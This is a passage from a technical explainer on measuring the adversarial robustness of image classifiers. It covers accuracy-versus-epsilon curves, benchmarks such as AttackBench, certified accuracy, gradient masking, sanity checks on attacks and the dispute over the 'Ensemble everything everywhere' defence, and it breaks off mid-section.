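Images that are very hard to attack have a large effect on the area under the curve. If model A's most resistant image withstood attacks up to 40 levels instead of 20, the model's area would rise from 7.6 to 9.6, but its accuracy at every budget below 20 levels would stay the same.

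### The argument for reporting the curve

The argument for treating the accuracy-versus-epsilon curve as the main evidence has three premises: robustness varies with epsilon, the curves of two defences can cross, and the epsilon used in a benchmark is a convention. If all three hold, a ranking at one epsilon may depend as much on the choice of epsilon as on the defences.

Robust accuracy is by definition a function of ε, and Göpfert, Göpfert and Hammer (2019) proposed studying it as one in *Adversarial Robustness Curves*. They called the usual choices of ε and norm "somewhat arbitrary" and plotted error instead of accuracy, so their curves rise. They also examined how the norm affects the curve. For a linear classifier, changing the norm only stretches or compresses the curve, because an image's distance from the boundary in one norm is a fixed multiple of its distance in another.

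That relationship doesn't hold when the boundary is curved. In one of their examples, every point lies at an ℓ2 distance of 1 from a parabola, so the ℓ2 curve jumps from no errors to all errors at a single budget, while the ℓ1 and ℓ∞ curves rise in steps. A network's boundaries are not straight either, so an evaluator can't obtain the network's ℓ2 curve by rescaling its ℓ∞ curve.

Risse, Göpfert and Göpfert (2020), in *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective*, proved that curves can cross in almost any pattern. For any choice of budgets at which one classifier should win, say 1, 4 and 8, and others at which its rival should win, say 2, 6 and 16, there is a dataset and a pair of classifiers that give exactly those results. The proof puts the data on a line with a wide gap between two classes. The first classifier's boundary is at the left edge of the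 gap, and the second's is at the right edge. Small perturbations can then fool the first classifier only on left-hand points and the second only on right-hand points, so the positions of the points on each side shape only one of the curves.

The theorem shows what is possible, but not how often it happens in real networks. Risse and colleagues tested five published CIFAR-10 networks in ℓ∞. The table converts their error rates to accuracies.

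| Training method | 1/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 40% | 1% | 0% |
| Adversarial training | 62% | 32% | 8% |
| Wong and Kolter's certified training | 57% | 43% | 27% |
| Margin training plus adversarial training | 58% | 37% | 16% |
| Margin training for several norms | 46% | 26% | 9% |

Among the four defences, adversarial training has the highest accuracy at an epsilon of 1/255 and the lowest at 8/255. It is last by only one percentage point, but compared with Wong and Kolter's method it goes from 5 points ahead to 19 points behind. These networks had only two convolutional layers and were far less accurate than current ones. The results show that accuracy curves can cross within the usual range of epsilon, but they are weak evidence about how often this happens with strong defences.

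*Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (Dong, Fu and colleagues, 2019) tested larger networks, using 15 attacks on 16 defences, eight of them for CIFAR-10. It found that TRADES was more accurate than Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained network at ε = 0.05 but less accurate at ε = 0.15. These values are about 13 and 38 levels on the 0–255 scale, so the curves cross well above the reference epsilon. A change of 38 levels is close to the amount of noise that Carlini and colleagues say makes most CIFAR-10 images unrecognisable, and few users would choose a defence for its accuracy at that epsilon.

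Dong and colleagues' figures contain another, more important crossing. Mądry and colleagues' network has higher clean accuracy than TRADES (87.3% against 84.9%), but TRADES is more accurate at 8/255 under BIM, the forerunner of PGD (56.8% against 48.3%). The curves therefore cross between 0 and 8/255. Such crossings are common because many defences increase robustness but reduce clean accuracy. A benchmark that reports both clean and robust accuracy shows that the curves cross, but not at which epsilon.

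Dong and colleagues strongly advised researchers to use accuracy-versus-ε curves as their main measure. They also plotted accuracy against the number of attack steps or queries at a fixed ε, which distinguishes a defence that fails after ten steps from one that lasts for a hundred.

The premise about convention is the easiest to support, because the 2017 choice of 8 levels came with no stated reason for that exact value. Risse and colleagues looked at 22 robustness papers from three conferences in 2019 and 2020. Twelve reported results at only one budget, five used at least two, and five covered a wide range. Three of the last five analysed randomised smoothing, which produces a radius for each image anyway.

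The convention of measuring at 8/255 can also influence how researchers build defences, because a training method can score well by moving the class boundaries only just past 8 levels. An accuracy curve makes this kind of overfitting visible. In two of Risse and colleagues' curves, for MNIST and a similar dataset of clothing pictures, the slope changed near 0.1, the budget used in training. They called this change a possible sign of overfitting to that budget.

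### AttackBench: how close an attack comes to the smallest distance

How reliable the curve is depends on the perturbation distances used to compute it. *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024) scores attacks by how small their perturbations are. It covers 102 implementations of 20 attacks, tested on five CIFAR-10 and four ImageNet networks. Each attack may use up to 2,000 queries per image, where a query is one forward or one backward pass. For attacks that run at a fixed ε, the benchmark searches over ε so that they also return a distance.

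For each image, the benchmark takes the shortest distance that any attack found. The resulting curve is the best available estimate of the true one, and Cinà and colleagues score every attack against it:

optimality = (ρ(0)·ε₀ − area under the attack's curve) / (ρ(0)·ε₀ − area under the best curve)

Here ρ(0) is the clean accuracy, ε₀ is the budget at which the best curve reaches zero, and both areas stop at ε₀. An attack that never succeeds within ε₀ scores 0, and one that matches the best distance on every image scores 1.

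If model A's distances are the best known, then ρ(0) = 0.9, ε₀ = 20 and the area is 7.6. An attack that needs two more levels on each of the nine correctly classified images has an area of 9.2 up to 20 levels, so its optimality is (18 − 9.2)/(18 − 7.6), or about 85%. Cinà and colleagues average this score over networks, because an attack may work well on one network and fail on another.

On CIFAR-10, the best average scores were 98.4% in ℓ0, 93.2% in ℓ1, 92.9% in ℓ2 and 97.6% in ℓ∞. The ℓ∞ winner was a targeted version of APGD, a fixed-budget attack. No attack reached 100% in any norm, which supports combining several attacks. The implementation mattered as much as the choice of attack. In ℓ1, the original implementation of APGD scored 90.9%, while the version in the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox scored 26%, mainly because it used five random starts instead of one and ran out of queries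 before testing smaller budgets.

Sheatsley, Pauley and colleagues (2022) used a similar idea earlier in *The Space of Adversarial Strategies*. They split existing attacks into components and recombined them into 576 attacks, 568 of them new. They plotted the lowest accuracy that any attack reached at each budget, and ranked the attacks by the area between each attack's accuracy curve and this lowest curve. The attacks' relative performance varied greatly with the dataset, the norm and whether the network was robust, so an evaluator can't rely on one attack being the best everywhere.

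### Thirty defences compared across four norms

In *Adversarial Frontiers*, Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) extended this approach from attacks to defences. They tested 30 robust networks, 20 for CIFAR-10 and ten for ImageNet, on 1,000 images for each combination of network and norm. Their pool contained seven minimum-norm attacks, including FMN and a new minimum-norm version of APGD. Where an attack allowed it, they added five random restarts and also ran versions aimed at the nine most likely wrong classes. Each run could use up to 1,000 queries.

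Running the full pool on every network takes a lot of computation, so Scionis and colleagues looked for smaller sets that give nearly the same result. Their procedure starts with no attacks and repeatedly adds the run, or extension of a run, that raises average optimality most per extra query, until it reaches the query limit. This gave sets of 4,000, 8,000 and 12,000 queries per image, with each larger set extending the one before. They built the sets on 17 networks and tested them on the other 13, where average optimality differed by less than 0.4 points.

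Scionis and colleagues use the AttackBench formula, which they call the attack optimality index. By this measure, the largest set of attacks equalled or beat AutoAttack on all 13 test networks in ℓ1, on 12 in ℓ2 and on ten in ℓ∞. The comparison slightly favours the new sets because the best-known distances come from the same pool of attacks as the sets. AutoAttack also returns no distances, so they had to run it at ten budgets and join the results with straight lines. Where the true curve falls below these lines, AutoAttack looks weaker than it is.

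At the reference epsilons alone, the results were closer.

| Norm | Test networks where the 12,000-query set equals or beats AutoAttack | Average difference |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ1 | 10 of 13 | 0.6 points lower accuracy |
| ℓ2 | 13 of 13 | 1.5 points lower accuracy |
| ℓ∞ | 5 of 13 | 0.2 points higher accuracy |

AutoAttack therefore remains marginally better at the one task most CIFAR-10 papers need, an ℓ∞ result at 8/255.

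To rank defences, Scionis and colleagues imagine a network that resists each image as well as the best real network does. Its distance for an image is the largest that any of the tested networks achieved, and they call its curve the defence frontier. The defence optimality index of a network f is:

DOI(f) = (area under f's curve) / (area under the defence frontier)

If the distances for models A and B above refer to the same ten images in the same order, the larger values in each pair are 0, 1, 5, 6, 7, 9, 10, 12, 14 and 20, with a mean of 8.4. Model A then has an index of 7.6/8.4, or 90%, and model B has 76%.

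The index divides every network's area by the same number, and the area extends to a budget at which every curve has reached zero. It therefore ranks networks in the same order as mean distance, one of the two summaries that Carlini and colleagues recommended in 2019. The index adds a scale on which 100% means the best result on every image. It also shares the mean's weakness, because an image that is misclassified only at a very large budget counts heavily.

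#### How far the rankings move

Scionis and colleagues reran AutoAttack's ranking at ten budgets. In ℓ2, 17 of the 20 CIFAR-10 defences moved by at least five places. In ℓ∞, all ten ImageNet defences moved by at least two. Some of this movement is probably noise, because 1,000 images are too few to reliably separate defences with similar accuracy, and at large budgets the order depends on the few images still classified correctly. The tested budgets also include some below the reference epsilon, where differences in clean accuracy affect the ranking more.

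In one ℓ2 comparison, a network by Wang and colleagues has 70.3% robust accuracy at the reference budget of 0.5 and one by Maini and colleagues has 58.9%, but the order clearly reverses at larger budgets. Maini and colleagues' network also has a slightly higher index, 60.4% against 59.5%. This is largely because Maini and colleagues trained against ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ attacks together, while Wang and colleagues trained only against ℓ∞ attacks.

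There is less evidence of crossings in ℓ∞, the norm used by the main CIFAR-10 leaderboard. Scionis and colleagues report only one pair of defences that changes order beyond the reference epsilon, and it is on ImageNet, but their scores suggest that CIFAR-10 has others. At 8/255, a large network by Gowal and colleagues is less accurate than one by Cui and colleagues (66.7% against 67.9%), but it has the higher index (87.7% against 83.8%). The two curves must cross beyond 8/255 unless the Gowal network gains all of its extra area below that epsilon.

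Defences can also nearly tie at 8/255 and differ at other epsilons. At 8/255, a network by Addepalli and colleagues has 51.2% robust accuracy and one by Engstrom and colleagues has 51.5%, but their indices are 69.3% and 62.5% respectively. Addepalli and colleagues designed their method for large perturbation budgets, and a leaderboard at 8/255 can't show that advantage.

Changing the norm has a much larger effect than changing ε. The table shows where five CIFAR-10 defences rank among the 20 on the index.

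| Defence | Norm of the training attacks | ℓ0 | ℓ1 | ℓ2 | ℓ∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gowal and colleagues (large network) | ℓ∞ | 13 | 14 | 16 | 1 |
| Rade and Moosavi-Dezfooli | ℓ2 | 5 | 2 | 1 | 12 |
| Jiang and colleagues | ℓ1 | 3 | 1 | 3 | 16 |
| Zhong and colleagues (TRADES version) | ℓ0 | 1 | 18 | 18 | 18 |
| Maini and colleagues | ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ | 2 | 3 | 7 | 15 |

The best ℓ∞ defence ranks in the bottom half in every other norm, and the best ℓ0 defence ranks 18th in the other three. Maini and colleagues' network ranks 15th in ℓ∞ even though it was trained against three norms at once. A complete ℓ∞ curve would not show how a defence performs in other norms, so a claim of general robustness needs a curve in each norm.

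#### Early rejection and the study's limits

More queries can only lower a measured curve, so an evaluator can stop early once a new network's curve lies entirely below that of a fully tested network. In ℓ∞, the curve of Maini and colleagues' network after 4,000 queries is already below the 12,000-query curve of Gowal and colleagues' large network, so stopping there saves two thirds of the computation. If the new network's curve lies above the old one after 4,000 queries, it still needs the full test.

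Scionis and colleagues state three main limits. Their scores are relative to the attacks and defences in the pool, so a new defence that raises the frontier lowers every other network's index without changing their order. Building the attack sets beforehand takes a lot of computation, which the limit of 12,000 queries doesn't include. The pool contains only gradient-based white-box attacks, so a defence with gradient masking could receive an undeservedly high score. In AutoAttack, Square Attack offers some protection against this.

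### The case for a single reference epsilon

A shared budget lets readers compare a 2026 defence with one from 2018, because both papers report accuracy at 8/255. Curves from different attacks, epsilon grids and image subsets are hard to compare, so results would become less comparable if researchers stopped reporting accuracy at 8/255 and each chose their own epsilon range or area under the curve to report.

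Testing at a single budget also takes less computation. At the reference epsilons, AutoAttack used between 192 and 6,691 queries per image on Scionis and colleagues' 13 ℓ∞ test networks. Repeating it at ten budgets can take several times as long. Risse and colleagues list computation as a limitation of their proposal. Minimum-norm attacks reduce the computation needed, but AutoAttack's slight lead in ℓ∞ suggests they don't yet fully replace a strong fixed-budget attack.

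Carlini and colleagues insist that an attack refutes a defence only if it respects the defence's stated threat model. If a network's designers claim robustness up to 8/255, a collapse in accuracy at 12/255 shows a limitation of the defence but does not refute the claim. The curve beyond 8/255 is still useful because it shows how the network behaves outside the threat model.

Most importantly, testing a weak attack at more epsilons doesn't make it stronger. *DRIFT* (2025) reports the accuracy of a defended image classifier under PGD when the attacker doesn't know about the defence. Accuracy falls smoothly from 76.1% at 2/255 to 68.3% at 8/255 and 58.6% at 20/255. The paper rightly calls these results only an upper bound and reports adaptive tests separately. Every point comes from the same uninformed attack, so every point may be too high, and the smooth decline doesn't show otherwise. Some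 failed attacks leave visible signs in the curve, such as a rise or an early plateau, but others don't.

These objections are good reasons to keep 8/255 marked on the curve, but much weaker reasons to report only that point. Testing every defence with the same attack and images at just 2, 4, 8, 12 and 16 levels would reveal most crossings that matter in practice. The evaluator can then report the budget at which two defences change order, and readers can choose between them according to the perturbations they expect.

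### Certified accuracy curves

A certified curve gives a lower bound on robust accuracy at every radius. *Accelerated Smoothing* (2024) defines certified accuracy at radius r as the share of test images that the classifier labels correctly with a guarantee that the label stays the same within an ℓ2 distance of r. Certification gives each image a radius, and sorting these radii produces the curve, just as sorting the distances from a minimum-norm attack does.

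A certified curve can prove that one defence is more robust than another, which attacks alone can't do. If one defence's certified curve is above another's attack curve at some ε, in the same norm and on the same images, the first defence is more robust on those images at that ε, and no future attack can reverse the order. On CIFAR-10, certified accuracy is usually too low for this. Carlini and colleagues add that a proof covers only the images tested.

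Randomised smoothing, which classifies many noisy copies of an image, has a further complication. If the noise has standard deviation σ, the usual certified radius is:

r = σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

Here p is a cautious estimate of how often the classifier gives the correct class to a noisy copy, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. The number of copies limits how high p can be. At 99.9% confidence, the radius is at most 1.5σ with 100 copies and 3.8σ with 100,000, even if every copy receives the correct class. In *Accelerated Smoothing*, a baseline that used the same network with only 100 copies therefore dropped quickly to 0% certified accuracy, and its average radius was less than half that of the full procedure.

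The average certified radius is the area under the certified curve, and many smoothing papers use it to rank methods. Sun, Mao and colleagues (2024) proved in *Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing* that a trivial classifier can make it as large as desired. For example, a CIFAR-10 classifier that always answers "cat" is right on the 1,000 cats in the test set, and no perturbation can change its answer. The area under an attack curve has the same flaw. In ℓ∞, this classifier keeps 10% accuracy up to 255 levels, which gives it an area of 25.5 levels, more than three times model A's.

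Sun and colleagues also found the problem in existing training strategies, which raised the average radius on CIFAR-10 while consistently making networks less robust on hard images. They matched the best published average by discarding hard images during training and concentrating on easy ones. They recommend reporting the whole distribution of p across the test images instead of the average, because the distribution shows a loss on hard images even when gains on easy ones raise the average.

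## Checking the attack: results that are too good for the defence or for the attacker

If the attack misses adversarial examples within ε, the measured robust accuracy is too high and the defence looks stronger than it is. If a coding error lets the attack change pixel values by more than ε, the measured accuracy is too low, and the attack seems to have broken a defence that may have held. Even a weak attack gives an upper bound on robust accuracy, provided its perturbations stay within ε.

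Evaluators detect a failed attack by giving it a larger perturbation budget, more steps or more knowledge of the defence, and checking how the results change. They detect an attack that exceeds its budget by measuring the attacked images. Both errors occurred within a few months in tests of one defence published in 2024. A standard attack left it with 62% accuracy on CIFAR-10, which was far too high, and a stronger attack then cut this to 4%, which was too low.

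### Gradient masking

Gradient masking is one of the most common reasons for an attack to fail. When it occurs, the gradient at an image doesn't point usefully towards nearby adversarial examples, so PGD moves without making progress or doesn't move at all, and the evaluator counts the image as robust.

One common cause is a component with no useful gradient, such as JPEG compression or rounding. Its output stays the same over a small range of inputs and then jumps to a new value, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere. Another is randomness. If a defence randomly shifts or blurs each image before classifying it, the gradient changes from one PGD step to the next, and the steps can undo one another.

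A third cause is the rounding that the DLR loss was designed to avoid, which occurs when a network is very confident. Mahmood, Verma and colleagues (2025) traced a case of this in *Busting the Paper Ballot*. They studied classifiers that decide whether a voter has marked a bubble on a scanned ballot, using 40 × 50 pixel images and two classes rather than CIFAR-10. For one marked bubble, a network gave raw scores of 49.2 for "mark" and −48.6 for "blank". The probability of "blank" should have been about 3 × 10⁻⁴³, but the computer rounded it to zero. With cross-entropy, the gradient at the last layer is the predicted probabilities minus the correct ones, here (1, 0) − (1, 0) = (0, 0). Backpropagation multiplies by this zero, so the gradient is zero at every earlier layer too. For a similar image with scores of 18.5 and −18.1, the probability of "blank" was 1.3 × 10⁻¹⁶. Because this was not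 rounded to zero, PGD could still use the gradient, as it needs only the signs.

These ballot networks had no defence. Ordinary training had simply made them extremely confident.

Boytsov, Joshi and Condessa (2024) found in *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks* that training can also mask gradients without any rounding. They put a small denoising network in front of an ordinary classifier, froze the classifier, and adversarially trained only the denoiser, at a very low learning rate and for at most one pass through the training images. The table gives accuracy at 8/255 on 500 CIFAR-10 images.

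| Attack | Classifier alone | With the denoiser in front |
|---|---|---|
| None | 91% | 91% |
| PGD, 50 steps, five restarts | 0% | 88% |
| AutoAttack's gradient attacks | not run | 75% |
| Square Attack, which uses no gradients | 1% | 1% |
| PGD with gradients estimated from queries | 3% | 5% |
| PGD that bypasses the denoiser's gradient | not run | 0% |

An evaluator has to test this design for gradient masking, because reading the architecture isn't enough to rule it out. Masking is possible even though every part has a proper gradient and the denoiser has a shortcut connection of the kind designers add to help gradients flow.

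### What a working attack must do

Most of the tests below come from the checklist by Carlini and colleagues. Each follows from what the attacker is allowed to do, so a failed test points to a fault in the attack or the surrounding code.

| Test | Why it must hold | Usual fault if it fails |
|---|---|---|
| At ε = 0, accuracy equals clean accuracy | The attacker can change nothing | Wrong image range, or different test images |
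| Accuracy never rises as ε grows | A larger budget contains every smaller one | An attack that gets stuck or overshoots |
| Accuracy reaches zero with no limit on ε | The attacker can submit a picture of another class | Zero gradients, or a coding error |
| Many steps beat one step | An iterative attack can take the same step and then correct it | Bad step size, or gradient masking |
| White-box attacks beat black-box attacks | An attacker with the whole model can also run any black-box attack | Gradient masking |
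| Doubling the steps changes nothing | Otherwise the search stopped too early | Too few steps, or steps that are too small |

The test at ε = 0 can catch a fault in the model as well as in the attack. Boytsov and colleagues mention that programmers sometimes leave a PyTorch model in training mode, where dropout randomly switches off parts of the network. Accuracy at ε = 0 then usually falls below the model's normal clean accuracy.

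One of the ballot networks failed the test that accuracy must never rise as epsilon grows. Under APGD with the cross-entropy loss, its accuracy was 49.2% at 16/255, 2.0% at 32/255 and zero at 64/255, but 45.3% at 255/255. Every image that fooled it at 64/255 was also available at 255/255, so the 45.3% figure can't be right. When Mahmood and colleagues replaced cross-entropy with the difference between the two raw scores, accuracy reached zero at 64/255 and stayed there.

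This test only works on the raw results. If the program reuses successful perturbations from smaller budgets, which is otherwise good practice, measured accuracy can't rise with the budget, however the attack performs. A rise of a few correctly classified images can also come from random starting points, so only a larger rise matters.

### Zero or random guessing

Carlini and colleagues write that accuracy at high distortion should fall to the level of random guessing, but also that the curve should extend until it reaches 0%. On CIFAR-10, these endpoints differ by ten percentage points.

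Once the attacker can turn every image grey, a defence can do no better than random guessing, and a working attack should reduce an ordinary classifier's accuracy to zero. At ε = 1 on the 0–1 range, the attacker can submit any image. If the classifier gives at least two different answers across all possible images, then every test image can be changed into one that it labels with a wrong class, so its true robust accuracy at ε = 1 is exactly zero.

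The exception is a classifier that always gives the same answer, such as "cat", which keeps 10% at every ε. A classifier that picks a class at random for each query also scores about 10%, if the evaluator counts one fresh answer per image. When a curve levels off at 10%, the evaluator can check for both cases by looking at the predictions on clean images. If they include several classes and don't change from run to run, the attack has failed.

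The ballot study shows why zero accuracy is a better standard than random guessing. Mahmood and colleagues attacked one network with the momentum iterative method, a relative of PGD that carries part of each step's direction into the next. The network kept about 16% accuracy at ε = 255/255. Half the test images were marks and half were blanks, so random guessing would have scored 50%. The attack would therefore pass a check against random guessing, even though it fell short of zero.

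On the rest of that curve, accuracy was 16.6% at all six budgets from 4/255 to 255/255, and PGD gave the same figures. Larger budgets made no difference, most likely because the gradient was zero for the images still classified correctly and the attacks never moved them. With the other loss, APGD reduced the same network's accuracy to 0% at 4/255, so none of the 16.6% was robust accuracy.

### Why a one-step curve can rise again

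Under FGSM, accuracy can rise as ε grows even when the gradients are sound. In *The Effects of Image Distribution and Task on Adversarial Robustness*, Kunhardt, Deza and Poggio (2021) attacked undefended CIFAR-10 networks with FGSM at budgets up to 0.3, or 76.5 levels. Accuracy on some networks fell and then partly recovered as ε grew. They explain that a large step can saturate the image, after which accuracy tends towards chance.

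FGSM always takes the full step, so a larger budget changes the one image it tries but doesn't give it more images to choose from. Suppose a network misclassifies a frog when the pixel values move 5 to 30 levels in the direction FGSM picks, and recognises it again beyond that. FGSM succeeds at ε = 8 and fails at ε = 40. PGD at ε = 40 can stop anywhere within the limit, including at 8 levels.

Accuracy recovers towards 10% because a very large step hides the image under a pattern calculated from the gradient at the original image. The network's prediction then has little to do with the original class, so it is right by chance about one time in ten. If a smaller ε had already pushed accuracy below 10%, accuracy rises back towards that level.

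A rebound to about 10% under FGSM therefore reflects a limitation of FGSM and is weak evidence for or against gradient masking. A rise under PGD, or one that goes well above 10%, needs another explanation. Kunhardt and colleagues compare networks by the area under their accuracy curves, and a rebound can distort that comparison because it adds area without any gain in robustness.

### More steps and more knowledge

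An iterative attack that does worse than a single-step attack is a strong warning that the iterative attack isn't working properly. On a ballot network trained only on clearly filled and clearly empty bubbles, FGSM reduced accuracy to zero at an epsilon of 255/255, while PGD, APGD and the momentum method all left it at 100%. Carlini and colleagues suggest plotting the loss against the number of steps for a single image. If the loss doesn't mostly move in the attacker's direction, a smaller step size may help.

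For CIFAR-10 at 8/255, they say that white-box attacks usually converge in fewer than 100 or 1,000 steps, while black-box attacks may need more than 100,000 queries. They also see little sense in a defence that resists 100 steps but not 1,000, since few realistic attackers would be limited to 100. However, an attack with a zero gradient passes the doubling test, because it gives the same result after 20 steps or 20,000.

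Comparing white-box and black-box attacks can reveal a defence that only seems robust because its gradients mislead the attacker, since a black-box attack doesn't need the gradient. Normally, the white-box attack lowers accuracy more. For an ordinary adversarially trained ResNet-18, Boytsov and colleagues measured 42% accuracy under standard PGD and 53% when PGD had to estimate its gradients from queries. With a denoiser in front of an undefended network, accuracy was 88% under standard PGD but 5% under the query-based version. The comparison should also be made image by image, since Carlini and colleagues expect the gradient-free attack to break very few images that the gradient-based attack can't.

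Randomness can defeat this test too. Boytsov and colleagues combined three networks with denoisers into an ensemble that picks one at random for each query. Square Attack depends on comparing the network's outputs before and after each small change to the image, and random switching makes those comparisons unreliable. The table shows results for a version built on classifiers with light adversarial training (at ε = 2/255), tested on 500 CIFAR-10 images at ε = 8/255.

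| Attack | One network | Random ensemble of three |
|---|---|---|
| None | 95.2% | 94.4% |
| AutoAttack's gradient attacks | 92.4% | 92.4% |
| The same, followed by Square Attack | 41.0% | 90.8% |
| Images made on the classifier without the denoiser | 15.2% | 18.2% |

The ensemble's evaluation used a version of AutoAttack for randomised defences, with Square Attack added. It measured 90.8% robust accuracy, about 17 points above the best entry on RobustBench, although the ensemble's true robust accuracy is less than 20%. RobustBench excludes randomised defences, but AutoAttack only prints a warning when run on one, which Boytsov and colleagues call easy to miss.

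### Indicators of attack failure

The tests above compare several attacks or budgets. *Indicators of Attack Failure* (Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues, 2022) instead defines six automatic warnings based on the details of a single run, each tied to a known fault and a way to fix it.

| Indicator | What triggers it | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Unavailable gradients | The gradient is zero or can't be computed | Approximate the gradient of the faulty component |
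| Unstable predictions | The loss changes by 10% or more, on average, within a tiny distance | Average the gradient over many random variations |
| Silent success | The attack found an adversarial example but returned a later image that fails | Return the best image found |
| Incomplete optimisation | The last ten steps still produced at least 1% of the total improvement in the loss | Use more steps or larger ones |
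| Transfer failure | The image fools the attacker's substitute but not the real defence | Attack a closer substitute |
| Unconstrained attack failure | The attack fails even with no limit on ε | Change the loss |

For unstable predictions, the program measures the loss L₀ at the image and the losses L₁ to L₁₀₀ at 100 random points within an ℓ2 distance of 0.001:

variability = average of |L₀ − Lᵢ| / |L₀|, capped at 1

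If the loss is 2.0 at the image and typically 1.7 or 2.3 at those points, the variability is 15% and the warning appears. An image does not visibly change over such a distance, so a sound loss should hardly change either.

Pintor and colleagues found the silent-success fault in the PGD code of Foolbox, CleverHans, the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox and Torchattacks, then the four most-used Python attack libraries. The code returned the last image even if an earlier one had fooled the network.

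They then repeated the original evaluations of seven defences on 100 images each, followed the warnings and repaired the attacks.

| Defence | Accuracy under the original attack | Main fault | After repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defensive distillation | 95% | Saturated outputs with no usable gradient | 1% |
| k-winners-take-all | 67% | Noisy gradients and discarded successes | 9% |
| Random input transformations | 32% | Gradients that changed at every query | 0% |
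| Ensemble trained for diversity | 48% | Only ten PGD steps | 0% |
| One detector from a set | 77% | Steps too small to make progress | 1% |
| JPEG compression | 74% | An attack that ignored the compression | 1% |
| Deep neural rejection | 75% | Too few steps, and a search trapped in the "reject" class | 3% |

k-winners-take-all, which keeps only the strongest signals in each layer, is Xiao and colleagues' defence, which repeated runs of Square Attack had reduced to 7.40%. Pintor and colleagues got 9% with gradients averaged over 2,000 noisy copies of the image. Two quite different attacks ended up close together, which makes it more likely that both are near the truth.

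The repairs also show how much measured robustness depends on the attack's loss. Defensive distillation kept 99% accuracy against APGD with cross-entropy, but 0% with the DLR loss. For the detector, cross-entropy was the stronger choice, reducing accuracy to 3% compared with 68% under DLR. An evaluator who used only one loss would have badly overestimated one of these defences.

As controls, Pintor and colleagues ran PGD on an undefended network and on an adversarially trained one. Accuracy under attack was 0% and 48% respectively, and no indicator was triggered. They also tested six recent defences, most of them from RobustBench. For each defence, the unconstrained attack failed on at least two of ten images, and they call these evaluations unreliable. Such a failure is a good reason to try another loss, but an attack that gets stuck with unlimited ε may still work well at 8/255, and ten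 images can't show how far off the published figures are. The absence of a warning doesn't prove that a defence is robust either. Pintor and colleagues compare their indicators to software tests, which find known bugs but can't show that none remain.

### Adaptive attacks

An adaptive attack is designed with full knowledge of the defence it targets. Carlini and colleagues tell defenders to ask which attack could defeat their method, and then to show that it doesn't. They regard resistance to an attacker unaware of the defence as the bare minimum. AutoAttack adjusts its own step sizes, but it cannot detect that a denoiser or a JPEG step is blocking its gradients.

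If a component has no useful gradient but returns nearly the same image it received, the attacker can run it normally and then, in the backward pass, treat it as if it had returned its input unchanged. This is called backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). It reduced the accuracy of Boytsov and colleagues' denoiser defence from 88% to 0%.

For random defences, the attacker computes the gradient several times with different random choices and averages the results, a method called expectation over transformation (EoT). If five runs give one pixel value slopes of +3, −1, +2, −2 and +1, the average is +0.6, so the attack raises the value. Carlini and colleagues advise trying the attack with the random choices fixed first, because an attack that still fails has some other fault.

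The attacker can also build a version of the defence without the component that hinders the attack, attack that version, and try the resulting images on the real defence. This is a transfer attack, and it works best when the two versions are as alike as possible.

An adaptive attack is new code, so it needs testing too. Carlini and colleagues recommend running it on networks known to be weak, since an attack that fails there will fail everywhere. A successful attack can also be wrong if its perturbations exceed the allowed limit.

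### The "Ensemble everything everywhere" dispute

In *Ensemble everything everywhere*, Fort and Lakshminarayanan (2024) reported about 72% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100 under AutoAttack at 8/255. They started from a network pretrained on ImageNet and used no adversarial training or other extra data. The CIFAR-10 figure was close to the best on RobustBench.

Their defence makes copies of the image at several resolutions, adds noise to each copy, and gives the whole stack to the network. It also attaches a small classifier to many of the network's layers, so that each layer casts its own vote. A rule called CrossMax combines the votes:

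1. In each layer, subtract the highest score from all the scores, so that the layer's favourite class gets 0.
2. For each class, subtract its best score across the layers.
3. For each class, keep only the third-highest score across the layers. The class with the highest remaining score wins.

Suppose four layers give cat and dog the scores (5, 2), (3, 1), (3, 4) and (0, 20). Averaging would choose dog because of the 20. CrossMax first subtracts each layer's highest score, which gives (0, −3), (0, −2), (−1, 0) and (−20, 0). It then subtracts each class's highest score, which changes nothing because both are 0. The third-highest score is −1 for cat and −2 for dog, so cat wins despite the 20.

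The same example shows how CrossMax can mask gradients. The result depends only on the second and third layers, so a small change to the first or fourth has no effect and the attack gets no gradient from them. The layers that determine the result can also switch abruptly as the image changes.

#### Signs of a failed attack

In *Gradient Masking All-at-Once* (November 2024), Zhang, Nikolić and colleagues argued that the defence wasn't robust. They trained it from the released code because the larger models behind the best published figures weren't public. Under AutoAttack, their models kept 61.8% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 47.9% on CIFAR-100, in line with the figures in the public code repository. The 62% often quoted for this defence comes from this evaluation, and the 72% comes from the original paper.

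The original evaluation had some evidence against gradient masking. An attack aimed at "cat", starting from a blank image with no limit on the perturbation, produced cat-like features. The gradients evidently carried some information, and an unbounded attack could reach its target, so the defence would probably have passed the zero-accuracy test. Zhang and colleagues answer that such gradients are common in robust networks but don't guarantee robustness.

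Two other tests did show signs of a problem. The first plotted the loss around an image. The surface was full of spikes, and it became much smoother when the random choices were fixed. The second test, devised by Zimmermann and colleagues, replaces the network's last layer with one trained so that every image has an adversarial example nearby. A sound attack should find all of these examples, but the original attack found 60%.

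Zhang and colleagues then built their own attack in stages, using only known techniques. They tested on 100 images and averaged ten runs. The table gives the accuracies from the first version of their paper.

| Stage | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 88.9% | 64.1% |
| AutoAttack | 61.8% | 47.9% |
| PGD with 500 steps | 54.0% | 34.6% |
| Attack a copy that averages the layers, then transfer the images | 32.6% | 22.2% |
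| Average the gradients over the random choices (EoT) | 27.5% | 19.5% |
| Continue with a few PGD steps on the full defence | 19.8% | 12.5% |
| Repeat that last stage several times | 3.5% | 0.3% |

Replacing CrossMax with a plain average caused the largest drop on CIFAR-10 before the final row. Continuing the attack on the full defence helped because the transferred images were already close to being misclassified, so even poor gradients were good enough.

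#### The budget error

The last row was wrong. *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (Fort, 2025) explains that each round of the attack limited its change to 8/255 relative to the previous round's output, whereas PGD's projection has to measure from the original image. After n rounds, the total change could therefore reach 8n/255.

With this error, a red value of 64 could rise to 72 in the first round, 80 in the second and 224 in the twentieth. Fort ran the code and recorded the largest change after each of the first four rounds.

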